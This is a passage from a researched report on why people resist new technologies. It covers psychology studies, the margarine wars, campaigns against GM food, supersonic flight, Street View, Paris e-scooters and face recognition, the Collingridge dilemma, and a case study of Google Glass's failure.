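The model explains why research starts again each time and why the evidence comes late. It does not show that the fears are false, and Orben does not claim it does. She thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, and she wants better research partly so that governments can spot such technologies quickly.

### Distrust of whatever came later

Psychologists have tested a simpler explanation: people distrust technologies that appeared after they were born. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with a total of 2,454 American adults recruited online. In the first, about 400 people read a short description of aerogel, a very light synthetic material that few of them knew. Half, chosen at random, were told it was invented 15 years before they were born, and the rest 15 years after. Everyone then rated its impact on society from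 −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). People who thought aerogel was older than they were rated it higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider a small effect.

This design is clean because only the date differs between the groups, but the result is fragile. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found average ratings of 1.15 for the "older" aerogel and 1.04 for the "newer" one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A study of that size would miss an effect as large as the original about three times in ten, so Wu's result weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. The average participant in both of Wu's groups thought aerogel had been mildly good for society, so even if the effect is real, it is a slight loss of enthusiasm and nothing like a panic.

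The other three studies used real technologies. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022), Fisher said that the studies covered more than 60 technologies, and that scepticism rose gradually with people's age when a technology appeared. Age at the time of invention strongly predicted people's attitudes.

These results are harder to interpret, because real technologies differ in more than when they were invented. The old ones on any list have survived, and makers and regulators have had decades to correct their faults. Someone who trusts a modern car more than a new gadget may be right. Fisher sees some sense in the preference, since time helps to sort out what is worth keeping. Familiarity can also keep people from noticing a technology's drawbacks. Fisher grew up with television and never questioned it, but he now wishes he had spent some of those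 hours playing the piano.

In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) studied fears for the young. They asked 202 adults what was causing the decline of today's youth, and combined the answers with complaints from history to list 24 technologies and social changes. In December 2019 they gave the list to 1,500 adults who resembled the American population in age, education, income and other respects. Each person ticked the items they had grown up with and, separately, those they thought were contributing to the decline of the young.

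Newer items attracted far more blame:

| Item | Share who said it was corrupting the young |
|---|---|
| Social media | 72.9% |
| The internet | 58.8% |
| Smartphones | 53.9% |
| Television | 31.0% |
| Radio | 5.3% |
| Reading novels | 2.1% |
| Ballroom dancing | 1.3% |

Protzko and Schooler tested whether personal experience mattered by comparing each person's views of items they had grown up with to their views of items they had not. Someone who disapproves of everything modern will blame many items of both kinds, so this method largely removes the effect of general pessimism. People were about nine percentage points more likely to blame an item if they had not grown up with it. The gap shrank to four points once the analysis accounted for some items having a worse reputation with everybody.

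Protzko and Schooler emphasise that lack of experience made people 56 per cent more likely to blame an item. On average, 21 per cent of people blamed a given item, so the 56 per cent figure seems to reflect the nine-point gap. The four-point gap would imply an increase closer to 20 per cent.

The researchers also did not randomly assign which technologies people grew up with. Children who had video games at home often had parents who approved of them, and may have inherited that approval. The researchers randomised only the order of the questions. The link between experience and belief was slightly stronger when people had to recall their own childhoods first, which is weak evidence that experience partly shapes belief.

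Unfamiliarity leaves much of the alarm about social media unexplained. Among people who had not grown up with it, 74 per cent thought it was corrupting the young, compared with 66 per cent of those who had. In a 2023 YouGov poll, Americans over 40 also judged social media far more harshly than smartphones, although both became common at around the same time. Protzko and Schooler explicitly make no claim about whether a given technology does harm.

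A person's general outlook may matter as well as their age. *Juxtaposing Nostalgia and Declinism* (Dang and colleagues, 2026) separated fondness for one's own past from the belief that society is getting worse. People who believed in decline responded less favourably to AI, and nostalgic people more favourably. If that holds up, nostalgia alone does not explain who is receptive to an alarm.

### The war on margarine

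Vague distrust of new things rarely produces a law unless somebody organises it, and the organisers are often incumbents. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, collected examples in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, warned the public that the rival alternating current would kill them. American horse breeders and dealers campaigned against the tractor, and the musicians' union fought recorded music. Juma argued that people resist new technologies mostly because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and less because the technologies are new.

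One of his cases, margarine, shows how far an incumbent can take a campaign. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine, which he made mainly from beef fat, in 1869, after Napoleon III called for a butter substitute. It reached the United States in the 1870s and sold well there because it was cheaper than butter and kept longer. Dairy farmers were already suffering from falling prices. According to *It's Not Butter! Oleomargarine, Consumption, and Labor Politics*, a historians' conference paper, the farmers saw that margarine could displace far more butter than earlier substitutes, such as sesame and peanut oil, ever had.

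The dairy industry's best argument against margarine was about fraud. Makers dyed the naturally pale margarine yellow, and some shopkeepers sold it as butter at the higher price. *The War on Margarine* (2002), published by the free-market group FEE, treats this complaint as a cover for protectionism. The fraud was real, but honest labels would have dealt with most of it, and the industry wanted much more than labels.

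In 1886 Congress passed the Oleomargarine Act, which required labels but also taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged manufacturers 600 dollars a year for a licence. Sentient Media describes a *Harper's Weekly* cartoon from the week the act passed, in which a sign by the Senate door announced that the bill had passed "to Please the Dairy Men".

The arguments in Congress went well beyond fraud. In *The butter battle*, Mangu-Ward quotes predictions from the 1886 record that "our soils will become barren" and that the dairy industry would be destroyed. She also quotes a warning that margarine would deprive infants of "life promoting vitamins". That warning must come from a later round of the fight, since nobody used the word "vitamin" until 1912. Popular collections of foolish predictions often contain such errors, which make past critics look sillier than they were.

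The dairy industry kept pushing for restrictions on margarine. Several states required sellers to dye margarine pink, until the Supreme Court struck down such a law in 1898. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. Makers responded by selling white margarine with a packet of dye, which customers kneaded in at home.

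Margarine also had powerful supporters. Chicago's meatpackers sold the fat used to make it, so many midwestern farmers backed it, and labour leaders wanted cheap food for workers. Distillations, a history of science magazine, attributes the public's unease partly to a fearful butter industry and partly to distrust of processed food. The campaign for butter grew into a wider protest against industrial society.

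Americans adopted margarine despite decades of restrictions. Many took to it when the government rationed butter during the Second World War, as the Science History Institute notes. Congress repealed the federal tax in 1950, and by the end of that decade Americans were eating more margarine than butter. Eleanor Roosevelt, the former first lady, appeared in a commercial for it in 1959. Some states kept their restrictions longer. Wisconsin banned yellow margarine until 1967, and the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* traces the fight in Minnesota.

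Margarine did turn out to have a serious health problem, though not one that the dairy lobby had warned about. In the twentieth century, manufacturers switched to vegetable oils and hardened them in a way that creates trans fats. These raise the risk of heart disease, and American regulators moved to remove them from food in 2015. The margarine of 1886 was a different product, made from beef fat, so the early alarm did not predict this harm.

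An incumbent has a reason to attack any rival that threatens its sales, whether or not the rival is dangerous, so its alarm is poor evidence of harm. It may be better evidence that the rival will sell, because dairy farmers are unlikely to have spent so much effort fighting a product they expected to fail.

### Newspapers, campaigners and makers

Among incumbents, newspapers have an unusual chance to spread alarm about a rival because they report the news. After American radio stations began taking newspapers' advertisers and breaking stories first, publishers pushed the networks into a short-lived agreement in December 1933 to air only two five-minute news bulletins a day.

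In October 1938, after Orson Welles broadcast a radio play about a Martian invasion, newspapers reported a national panic among listeners. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that the papers had greatly exaggerated it, partly to show that radio, their commercial rival, was an irresponsible source of news. In a telephone survey that night, only about 2 per cent of households said they were listening to the play. The commercial motive is plausible but hard to prove, because some listeners certainly were frightened and newspapers print dramatic stories even when they have no rival to discredit. The calm Dutch coverage of ChatGPT also suggests that a threat to their business does not always make newspapers alarmist.

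Campaigners often fit a new technology into a cause they already have. Charlotte Smith was lobbying on behalf of "fallen women" before she blamed the bicycle for prostitution. Fredric Wertham gave a more general justification in a passage Orben quotes, comparing raising children to gardening, where a good gardener who finds one diseased plant sprays the whole field. This argument could apply to anything new that children enjoy, because it requires so little evidence of harm. It also leaves out whatever good the spraying destroys, which is Orben's objection to precaution as a general policy.

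The makers of a technology can also profit from alarm. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and turns them into warnings. If a firm tells advertisers that its software can control what people buy, a critic who warns that the software can control people's minds is repeating the sales pitch, and may impress the firm's customers while frightening the public. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces an interview with Vinsel, describes predictions of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something" and applies his idea to social media, biotechnology and AI.

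Vinsel also thinks criti-hype draws attention to the wrong things. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complains that academic critics favour fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet over ordinary ones that are hurting people now.

This is a good reason not to take companies at their word, but it doesn't show that a particular fear is wrong, because a company may gain from a warning that is also true. Judging whether a claim of great power is exaggerated requires looking at what the product can do, and if the product is improving fast, the answer may be out of date within a year.

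### Resistance as pain

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, is more interested in what resistance to a technology does than in why people resist. In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology* (Bauer, 1995), he compares resistance to acute pain. When your hand hurts, you notice that something is wrong, attend to the hand, and move it off the stove. Bauer argues that resistance similarly draws promoters' attention to a fault in a technology and pushes them to change course. He objects to managers' habit of treating resistance as irrational, immoral or, at best, understandable but futile.

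He developed the idea while studying Raiffeisen, a Swiss banking group that introduced a new computer system in its central bank and branches between 1983 and 1991. For his doctoral thesis, *Resistance to Change* (Bauer, 1992), he analysed 134 documents, 34 long interviews, two staff surveys of about 300 people each, and performance data from 24 branches. *Resistance to change* (1991), an article from the project, reports that staff objections led the team in charge to improve the hardware, the software and how work was organised. Over three years, general scepticism turned into critical acceptance, and ease of use became more important in the bank's decisions.

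Bauer also studied how bad news can get lost inside an organisation. He compared interviews with official documents, because an organisation may notice resistance informally and never write it down. In his terms, the pain signal exists but something blocks it.

In Bauer's comparison of nuclear power, computers and biotechnology, the form of opposition depends on how a technology is adopted. A country either builds a nuclear power station or does not, so opponents had a single decision to fight and formed mass movements. People can use a computer for some tasks and refuse it for others, so resistance to computers split into many small choices. Bauer also estimates that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first nuclear power stations, 12 to 15 years after the corresponding stage for computers, and 8 to 10 years after it for biotechnology. These figures fit his suggestion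 that the public was reacting faster, though three cases are too few to establish a trend.

The pain analogy has limits. People feel pain in limbs they have lost, and some fatal diseases do not hurt until it is too late. In *Towards a functional analysis of resistance* (1995), Bauer calls his argument speculative and accepts that resistance can be harmful, though he regards that as secondary. He also admits that the members of a discussion group he thanks in his thesis did not believe pain was a good analogy.

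Still, his account and the idea that resistance is mere bias lead to different predictions:

| | If resistance is mere bias | If resistance works like pain |
|---|---|---|
| What people complain about | Much the same things with every technology | Particular faults of this one |
| Who complains most | People who have never used it | People who have run into the fault |
| If time passes and nobody fixes anything | Complaints fade | Complaints continue |
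| If someone fixes the fault | No extra fall in complaints | Complaints fall soon afterwards |

The bank study fits Bauer's account in one respect, since the complaints were specific enough for engineers to act on. The staff's growing acceptance is ambiguous, because by then they had both used computers for several years and received better ones. A stronger test would be to fix a fault at different branches in random order and check whether complaints fell first where it was fixed first.

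The historical cases support different explanations. People stopped talking about "bicycle face" although nobody had redesigned the bicycle to prevent it, as one would expect if the alarm came from bias. The complaints about cameras were more like a response to real harm. They concerned particular misuses, and people still complain about the one that privacy laws didn't address, which is strangers filming them without asking.

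Fading complaints are the hardest evidence to interpret, because people also get used to real harms. Someone who moves next to a motorway may stop mentioning the noise after a year but still sleep badly.

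## When has opposition stopped, delayed or changed a technology?

Lists of failed panics feature bicycles, radio and other technologies that became familiar, but tend to leave out products that opponents kept off the market, restricted or forced to change. Five such cases are genetically modified food in Europe, supersonic airliners, Google Street View in Germany, rental e-scooters in Paris and Facebook's face recognition.

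In each case the opponents got at least part of what they wanted, but they may not have caused it, since high costs or weak demand can also make a product fail. One way to check is to see how the same product did in a place or time where it met less resistance.

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. American farmers began planting GM varieties of the major field crops in 1996. By 2008 these varieties covered more than half of the land under maize, cotton and soybeans, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, and they now account for over 90 per cent of each crop. Farmers in the European Union grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that is grown mostly in Spain and makes up roughly 1 per cent of the EU's maize.

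European shoppers were at first willing to buy GM food. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than ordinary purée, and customers had bought about 1.8 million tins by 1999.

Public trust then fell, partly for reasons unrelated to GM crops. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after officials had said for years that beef was safe. That autumn American exporters shipped GM soybeans to Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged his experiment too flawed to support that conclusion, but supermarkets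 were already responding to public alarm. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its larger rivals followed in 1999.

European governments stopped approving new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. EU rules then required a label on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9 per cent GM. In principle, labels let shoppers choose, but manufacturers had mostly switched to non-GM ingredients by then, so few labelled products were on sale.

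Weak demand from farmers partly explains why Europe grows less GM crop than the United States. Europe grows little cotton or soy, and the pest that GM maize resists is a serious problem only in some regions. EU rules mattered too. Romanian farmers planted more than 100,000 hectares of GM soybeans in 2006, most of the country's soy crop, but had to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007 because the EU had not approved the crop for cultivation.

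In the shops, opposition is harder to separate from weak demand, because the campaign against GM food changed what customers wanted. Early sales of GM tomato purée suggest that many would have bought GM food without the controversy. The campaign's victory was also incomplete, since European livestock still eat large amounts of imported GM soy, and their meat and milk need no GM label.

### Supersonic airliners

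An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang, called a sonic boom. The boom can be heard along the plane's whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic airliner, and officials wanted to know whether the public would put up with the noise.

From February to July 1964, military jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, on a schedule of eight a day. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reports three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 residents:

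| Period | Average boom under the flight path (pounds per square foot) | Seriously annoyed | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Final 7 weeks | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

The booms grew stronger as the test went on, so the figures cannot show how much of the growing annoyance came from people tiring of them. Borsky thought loudness was the main cause, and he emphasised that an "overwhelming majority" could accept the booms. But about a quarter could not, even though almost a third of the city's residents had personal or family ties to aviation. Fewer than 5 per cent complained to the authorities, but this is a poor measure of how many minded, because 70 per cent did not know where to complain.

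*The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, gives William Shurcliff much of the credit for organising the opposition. Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory at Harvard and MIT, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. He sent newsletters to about 4,000 members using a homemade addressing machine. Newspapers widely reprinted his maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create.

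Meanwhile, Boeing's design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and a heavier plane makes a stronger sonic boom. One official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The Senate voted 52 to 41 against further funding in December 1970, and Congress ended the programme in March 1971.

The case history concludes that noise and pollution drew national attention to the plane, but that testimony about its poor economics decided the vote. Yet the economics had looked bad from the beginning. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification" for the plane, and Congress still funded it by wide margins until 1969. In *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, Horwitch (1982) finds it remarkable that the programme survived the 1960s, given its many technical,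 financial and political obstacles. The campaign probably explains why politicians finally acted on the economic weakness they had known about for years.

Pan Am and TWA, two leading American airlines, gave up their options to buy Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, at the end of January 1973, before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted its ban on civil supersonic flight over land on 27 March (AFP, 1973). Time described Pan Am's reasons as mainly financial. The airline calculated that Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Concorde also cost 46 million dollars with spares, against 25 million for a 747 that carried about three times as many people. Oil prices then roughly quadrupled within a year.

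These costs were probably enough to keep Concorde rare. The order of events does not entirely rule out the ban's influence because, as AFP noted, people had long expected the ban, so airlines could have planned for it. In a British parliamentary debate on 1 February, recorded in Hansard (1973), Tony Benn, who represented part of the city where Britain built Concorde, suggested that the American aircraft industry was behind the environmental pressure. The minister, Michael Heseltine, told the House that people had never turned down a chance to go faster, but most airlines chose not to buy Concorde at that price.

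The ban may now be ending. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, and a year later the agency published its proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposal would let airliners exceed the speed of sound over land if the pressure from the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a tenth of the average in the mildest phase of the Oklahoma City test. An aircraft can meet the limit by flying at a height and speed at which the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025.

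CNN's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that the FAA aims to finish the rule by mid-2027. An airliner will take longer. Boom first ran the core of its engine in November 2026, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, and the head of United Airlines expects the company to miss its 2029 target for the plane. The opponents of the 1960s have still shaped what engineers are trying to build. The FAA attributes the original ban to public backlash against test flights, and the new rule would still protect people on the ground from sonic booms.

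### Street View in Germany

Google Street View shows photographs that camera cars take along public roads. German authorities demanded that residents be able to have their homes blurred before the service opened. eWeek's *Google Says 3% of German Households to Block Street View* recounts how Google admitted in May 2010 that its cars had also collected about 600 gigabytes of data from people's Wi-Fi networks. Distrust grew after this admission.

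Google doubled the period for objecting online to eight weeks. By the deadline in October, 244,237 of the 8,458,084 households in Germany's 20 largest cities had opted out, or 2.89 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Less than 3 per cent of Germans opted-out of Street View*. Google stressed that the share was small. AP's *Google* (2010) reported that Peter Schaar, the federal data protection commissioner, thought the number was high and showed that citizens wanted to decide what appeared online. Opting out took some effort, so more people probably disliked the service than opted out, but the figure hardly suggests mass refusal. The effect on the pictures was larger than the percentage suggests, because one tenant's objection could blur a whole block of flats.

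Street View opened in Germany in November 2010. The following March a Berlin court ruled that Google could lawfully photograph houses from the street, but in April the company said it had no plans to publish more German images. It preferred to use its cars to improve its ordinary maps. Google probably made this decision because handling objections house by house had made Germany an expensive and unpleasant place to run the service. The cost of driving the cars and a general lack of interest are weaker explanations, since Google kept updating Street View in neighbouring countries.

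Google's old Street View pictures of Germany stayed online until the company replaced them in July 2023. Residents who still wanted their homes blurred had to ask again. Apple had introduced a similar service in German cities the year before with little protest. The opposition delayed Street View in most of Germany by about 12 years and won residents a way to opt out.

### Rental e-scooters in Paris

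Paris allowed companies to rent out electric scooters from 2018. Riders could leave them almost anywhere, and many left them across pavements. In 2020 the city limited rentals to three companies, with 15,000 scooters between them, and required riders to use marked parking spaces.

In April 2023 Paris asked residents whether to keep rental e-scooters. DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023) reports that 89 per cent voted against them, on a turnout of 7.5 per cent. Fewer than 7 per cent of registered voters therefore voted for the ban, which took effect that September. Scooters were most popular with younger residents, and The Week's *Paris bans e-scooter rentals* attributes the outcome to older voters.

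People took about 20 million trips in 2022, or between three and four a day for each scooter, so weak demand cannot explain the end of the service. Safety is a more plausible reason, since Paris recorded 459 accidents involving scooters and similar vehicles that year, three of them fatal. Defenders of the service cited a study commissioned by the city, in which 26 per cent of scooter users had ever had an accident while riding one, compared with 51 per cent of people who used Vélib, the public bicycle scheme. Fortune (2023) presents this as contradicting the city's claim that scooters were more dangerous. The comparison does not settle the matter, because Vélib opened in 2007 and its users may have ridden far more often and for many more years.

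Most scooter riders seem to have found another way to travel. Electrek (2023) reports that trips on dockless rental bikes rose from about 750,000 in September 2022 to nearly 2 million in September 2023, while the total for dockless bikes and scooters fell slightly. The timing and size of the jump suggest that many riders switched to bikes, though some of the growth might have happened without the ban. The scooter companies also rented out electric bikes, which the city still allowed, so they kept some of their customers. Parisians could still ride scooters they owned.

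### Facebook's face recognition

In 2010 Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in photographs that its users uploaded. The software turned each face into a template, a set of numbers describing it, and looked for a match among users' templates. It had to scan every face in a picture, including those of people who had never joined Facebook.

Facebook switched off its facial recognition feature in Europe in 2012 under pressure from the Irish data protection authority, then reintroduced it in 2018 for users who consented. In 2021 the company paid $650 million to settle a class action under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting biometric data without permission. That November its parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates.

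Facebook shut down its face-recognition system even though more than a third of its daily users, or more than 600 million people, had opted in, according to AP's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete more than 1 billion faces* (2021). Its parent company, Meta, cited social concerns and the lack of clear rules. *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform*, from the consultancy Forrester, suggested instead that the feature no longer brought in enough benefit to justify its cost. The two explanations overlap, because much of the cost came from lawsuits and distrust. Without them, Meta would have had little reason to remove a working feature that so many people had switched on.

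Meta ended the feature but kept the technology. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who pointed out at the time that the company was keeping DeepFace, the model behind the system. Meta had also said that it still saw a place for face recognition in a narrow set of uses. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch scam ads that used celebrities' faces and to help people locked out of their accounts. It extended these tools to Britain and the EU in 2025, and journalists have since reported plans to put face recognition in its camera glasses.

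### What the successful campaigns shared

These campaigns might have succeeded because they had few sellers or regulators to pressure, and because the products had close substitutes, harmed bystanders and had few committed users.

| Case | Few sellers or regulators to press | Close substitute | Bystander harm | Few committed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food in Europe | Yes: supermarket chains, EU governments | Yes: ordinary ingredients | Disputed: pollen spreading to other farms | Yes |
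| Supersonic flight over the US | Yes: Congress, the FAA | Partly: slower jets | Yes: sonic booms | Yes |
| Street View in Germany | Yes: one company | Partly: ordinary maps | Yes: pictures of people's homes | Yes |
| Paris e-scooters | Yes: the city, three companies | Yes: rental bikes | Yes: blocked pavements, collisions | No |
| Facebook's face recognition | Yes: one company | Yes: typing in a name | Yes: scans of non-users | Partly: many users, little reliance |

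Only the first condition fully holds in all five cases. This is weak evidence that it matters, because the section includes only cases in which opponents won something. Campaigns that failed may have had the same advantages.

Local bans on Kodak cameras did not noticeably slow sales, even though one company dominated the market and the cameras harmed bystanders. Nothing else let ordinary people take pictures as easily. Butter could replace margarine, but only for families who could afford it.

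GM crops in the United States are the most useful comparison, since the seeds and companies were largely the same as in Europe. American farmers had adopted the crops before a large campaign formed, and they had a financial reason to defend them. Most American food companies also kept using them. An exception was a beetle-resistant GM potato that Monsanto had sold to farmers. Around 2000, McDonald's and a few other big buyers told their suppliers they did not want it, and Monsanto withdrew it in 2001. Farmers had little reason to fight, because a new insecticide killed the same beetles. Opponents could win even in a country that had accepted GM maize and soy when there were a few powerful buyers to press and farmers had a good substitute.

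Harm to bystanders seems to help opposition succeed, but it doesn't seem essential, since European shoppers mostly worried about their own food. It mainly helps by bringing in people who lose nothing from a ban, such as Parisian voters who never rode scooters but often tripped over them.

The condition about users should depend on how much people would lose without the technology and whether they would organise to keep it. The number of users does not measure either. The scooters and face recognition both had plenty of users, but few of them tried hard to save the product.

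### The Collingridge dilemma

Opponents may do best before users have much to lose, but at that stage little is known about a technology's effects. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

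A technology becomes harder to control as people adapt to it. They buy equipment, learn skills, build businesses and pass laws that assume it will stay. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that this creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology, who resist control even when the harm is clear.

The dilemma fits GM crops well. European campaigners acted when the crops were new and few local farmers grew them, but there was little evidence about their long-term effects. An American who wanted to remove GM soy today would have almost three decades of evidence, but would have to change how nearly every soybean farmer in the country works.

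It fits the other cases less well. The sonic boom was predictable from physics, and the government could test the public's reaction with military jets years before it had an airliner. Parisians learned about blocked pavements within months. Facebook's system was more than ten years old and had hundreds of millions of users, but Meta could switch it off quickly because little else depended on it. Technologies therefore differ in how little people know about them early on and how hard they are to change later, and some allow years in which people know about a problem and can still fix it easily.

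Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that remain easy to correct when they turn out badly, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. Paris did something similar with its scooter contracts, which ran for a limited time and let the city end the service when they expired. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight also allowed for correction by exempting flights shown to cause no measurable boom on the ground. But a ban can become entrenched too. Engineers had little reason to develop a quiet airliner while the law kept it from flying at full speed over land, and 52 years passed before a president ordered the FAA to lift the ban.

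## Why did Google Glass fail, and why did later camera glasses sell?

People often blame public hostility for the failure of Google Glass. That is hard to test from Glass alone, because we can't know how it would have sold without the hostility. About ten years later, Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica began selling glasses with a better camera that was also harder to notice, and millions of people bought them. Comparing the two products gives some idea of how much of Glass's failure the fear of hidden cameras explains.

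### Google Glass from 2012 to 2023

Google co-founder Sergey Brin introduced Glass at the company's developer conference in June 2012 with live video from skydivers wearing it. *Augmented Life in the Public Sphere*, a master's dissertation (O'Sullivan, 2015), describes the publicity that followed, in which Glass featured in fashion shows and was worn by Oprah Winfrey and Prince Charles. In April 2013 Google began delivering an "Explorer" edition to selected buyers for $1,500, though according to a former employee, the team still regarded it as a prototype.

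The bans began even earlier, in March 2013, when the 5 Point Cafe, a bar in Seattle, announced one, partly as a joke. Other bars, cinemas and casinos followed. At a cinema in Ohio, staff removed a man wearing Glass, and federal agents questioned him about film piracy until they established that he had recorded nothing. Infopackets' *Is Google Glass a Threat to Privacy and Safety?* describes this case and that of a San Diego woman who got a ticket for driving while wearing Glass. She won in court because the officer could not prove that it was switched on.

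More than thirty privacy officials also asked Google for answers, according to *Google Glass and Privacy*, a page kept by EPIC, an American privacy group. Google (2013) replied that it was designing Glass with privacy in mind and that the product was not yet in full consumer release. In February 2014 Google itself used the word "Glasshole" when it advised Explorers to ask permission before filming people.

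Google held a one-day public sale in April 2014 and opened sales to all American adults the next month. On 15 January 2015 it announced that it would stop selling the Explorer edition, and sales ended four days later. The company called the project a successful pilot, but The Conversation remarked that month that people would quickly have forgotten the word "pilot" if Glass had sold well.

Google released an Enterprise Edition of Glass for factories, warehouses and hospitals in 2017 and an improved version in 2019. It stopped selling Glass altogether in March 2023.

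### What people said in surveys

The Conversation's post-mortem cited surveys in which 72, 90 and 92 per cent of people rejected Glass or smart glasses in general. The original polls behind the 72 and 90 per cent figures were less negative than those figures suggest.

The 90 per cent figure comes from a May 2013 CNET headline, "90 Percent of Americans Won't Wear Google Glass", quoted in ArnoldIT's *CNet Rains on Google Glass Parade with Report of Low Interest* (2013). BiTE Interactive, a mobile app company, had paid YouGov to survey 1,000 American smartphone owners. BGR reported that one in ten would be willing to wear Glass regularly, whatever it cost. The headline treated everyone else as unwilling to wear it at all, including people who might have worn it occasionally. According to HuffPost, only 38 per cent said they would not buy or wear Glass even if they could afford it. BGR also pointed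 out that one in ten smartphone owners was over 13 million people, which would have been a very large number of customers for such a strange device. Hardly anyone had tried Glass when YouGov ran the poll, but The Conversation dated it to around October 2014, which made it look like a verdict on a familiar product.

Infopackets reported that 72 per cent of people in a 2014 poll of 1,000 Americans by the research firm Toluna would not buy Glass because of privacy or safety concerns. Benton's *74% of Americans Won't Wear Google Glass Because of Privacy Worries*, which quotes the magazine Adweek, adds that two in five people named specific worries, such as hackers or secret recording. Toluna's Australian press release, which B&T's *Google Glass* (2014) reprints, reports that 28 per cent of Americans would consider buying Glass, so the 72 per cent may be everyone else, whatever their reasons.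 It may instead be the share of Americans with any privacy concern, since the Australian figure for that was 71 per cent. In that case, many of the worried were also possible customers, because 41 per cent of the Australians would still have considered buying Glass.

A Pew Research Center poll changed in a similar way when it was reported. EPIC's *Pew Survey Finds Opposition to Drones, Robots, and Google Glass* (2014) based its headline on the 53 per cent of Americans who disliked the idea of most people wearing implants or other devices that constantly show them information. The question was about a future society, and someone could dislike that prospect and still want smart glasses.

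Other pollsters asked different questions and got very different answers. Forrester surveyed more than 4,600 American adults in April 2013 and found that 12 per cent would wear a device like Glass if a trusted brand offered an interesting service. That is close to BiTE's one in ten, but Forrester's analyst took it as good news and predicted that Glass would be "the next iPhone". Pollfish's *Watch the GLASS* reported that more than 70 per cent of smartphone users polled were interested in buying Glass. BGR's *Poll shows Americans want wearables* (2013) covered a Harris poll in which far fewer were interested. IoT Now described a British poll about embarrassment, and Ask Your Target Market asked about the one-day sale.

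| Pollster and date | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, April 2013 | Over 4,600 US adults | Would you wear such glasses from a trusted brand? | 12% yes |
| YouGov, May 2013 | Americans, number not stated | Would you consider buying Glass? | 24% yes, 59% no |
| YouGov for BiTE, May 2013 | 1,000 US smartphone owners | Would you wear it regularly, whatever the price? | 10% yes |
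| Pollfish, 2013 | Smartphone users | Are you interested in buying it? | Over 70% yes |
| Harris, September 2013 | 2,577 US adults | Are you interested in a headset like Glass? | 20% yes |
| LoveMyVouchers, before the 2014 sale | 1,132 people, British website | Would you buy it? | 68% unlikely, from embarrassment |
| Toluna, 2014 | 1,000 Americans | Would you consider buying it? | 28% yes |
| Ask Your Target Market, April 2014 | Survey panel, number not stated | Will you buy it in this week's sale at $1,500? | 13% definitely or probably, 60% no, 27% had not heard of it |
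| Fortune, late 2014 | Number not stated | Are you likely to buy smart glasses? | 2% yes, 92% no |

In nearly all of these polls, most people were not interested. But the interested share ranged from 2 to over 70 per cent, depending heavily on how much commitment the question involved.

### Five explanations for the failure

*Case study*, a summary published by the US National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES), gives "no market demand" as the root cause of Glass's failure. It attributes the lack of demand partly to Glass offering users little that was new, and partly to its developers neglecting privacy, security and social awkwardness. The summary draws on published articles, including newspaper reports, so it mostly reflects what journalists already thought.

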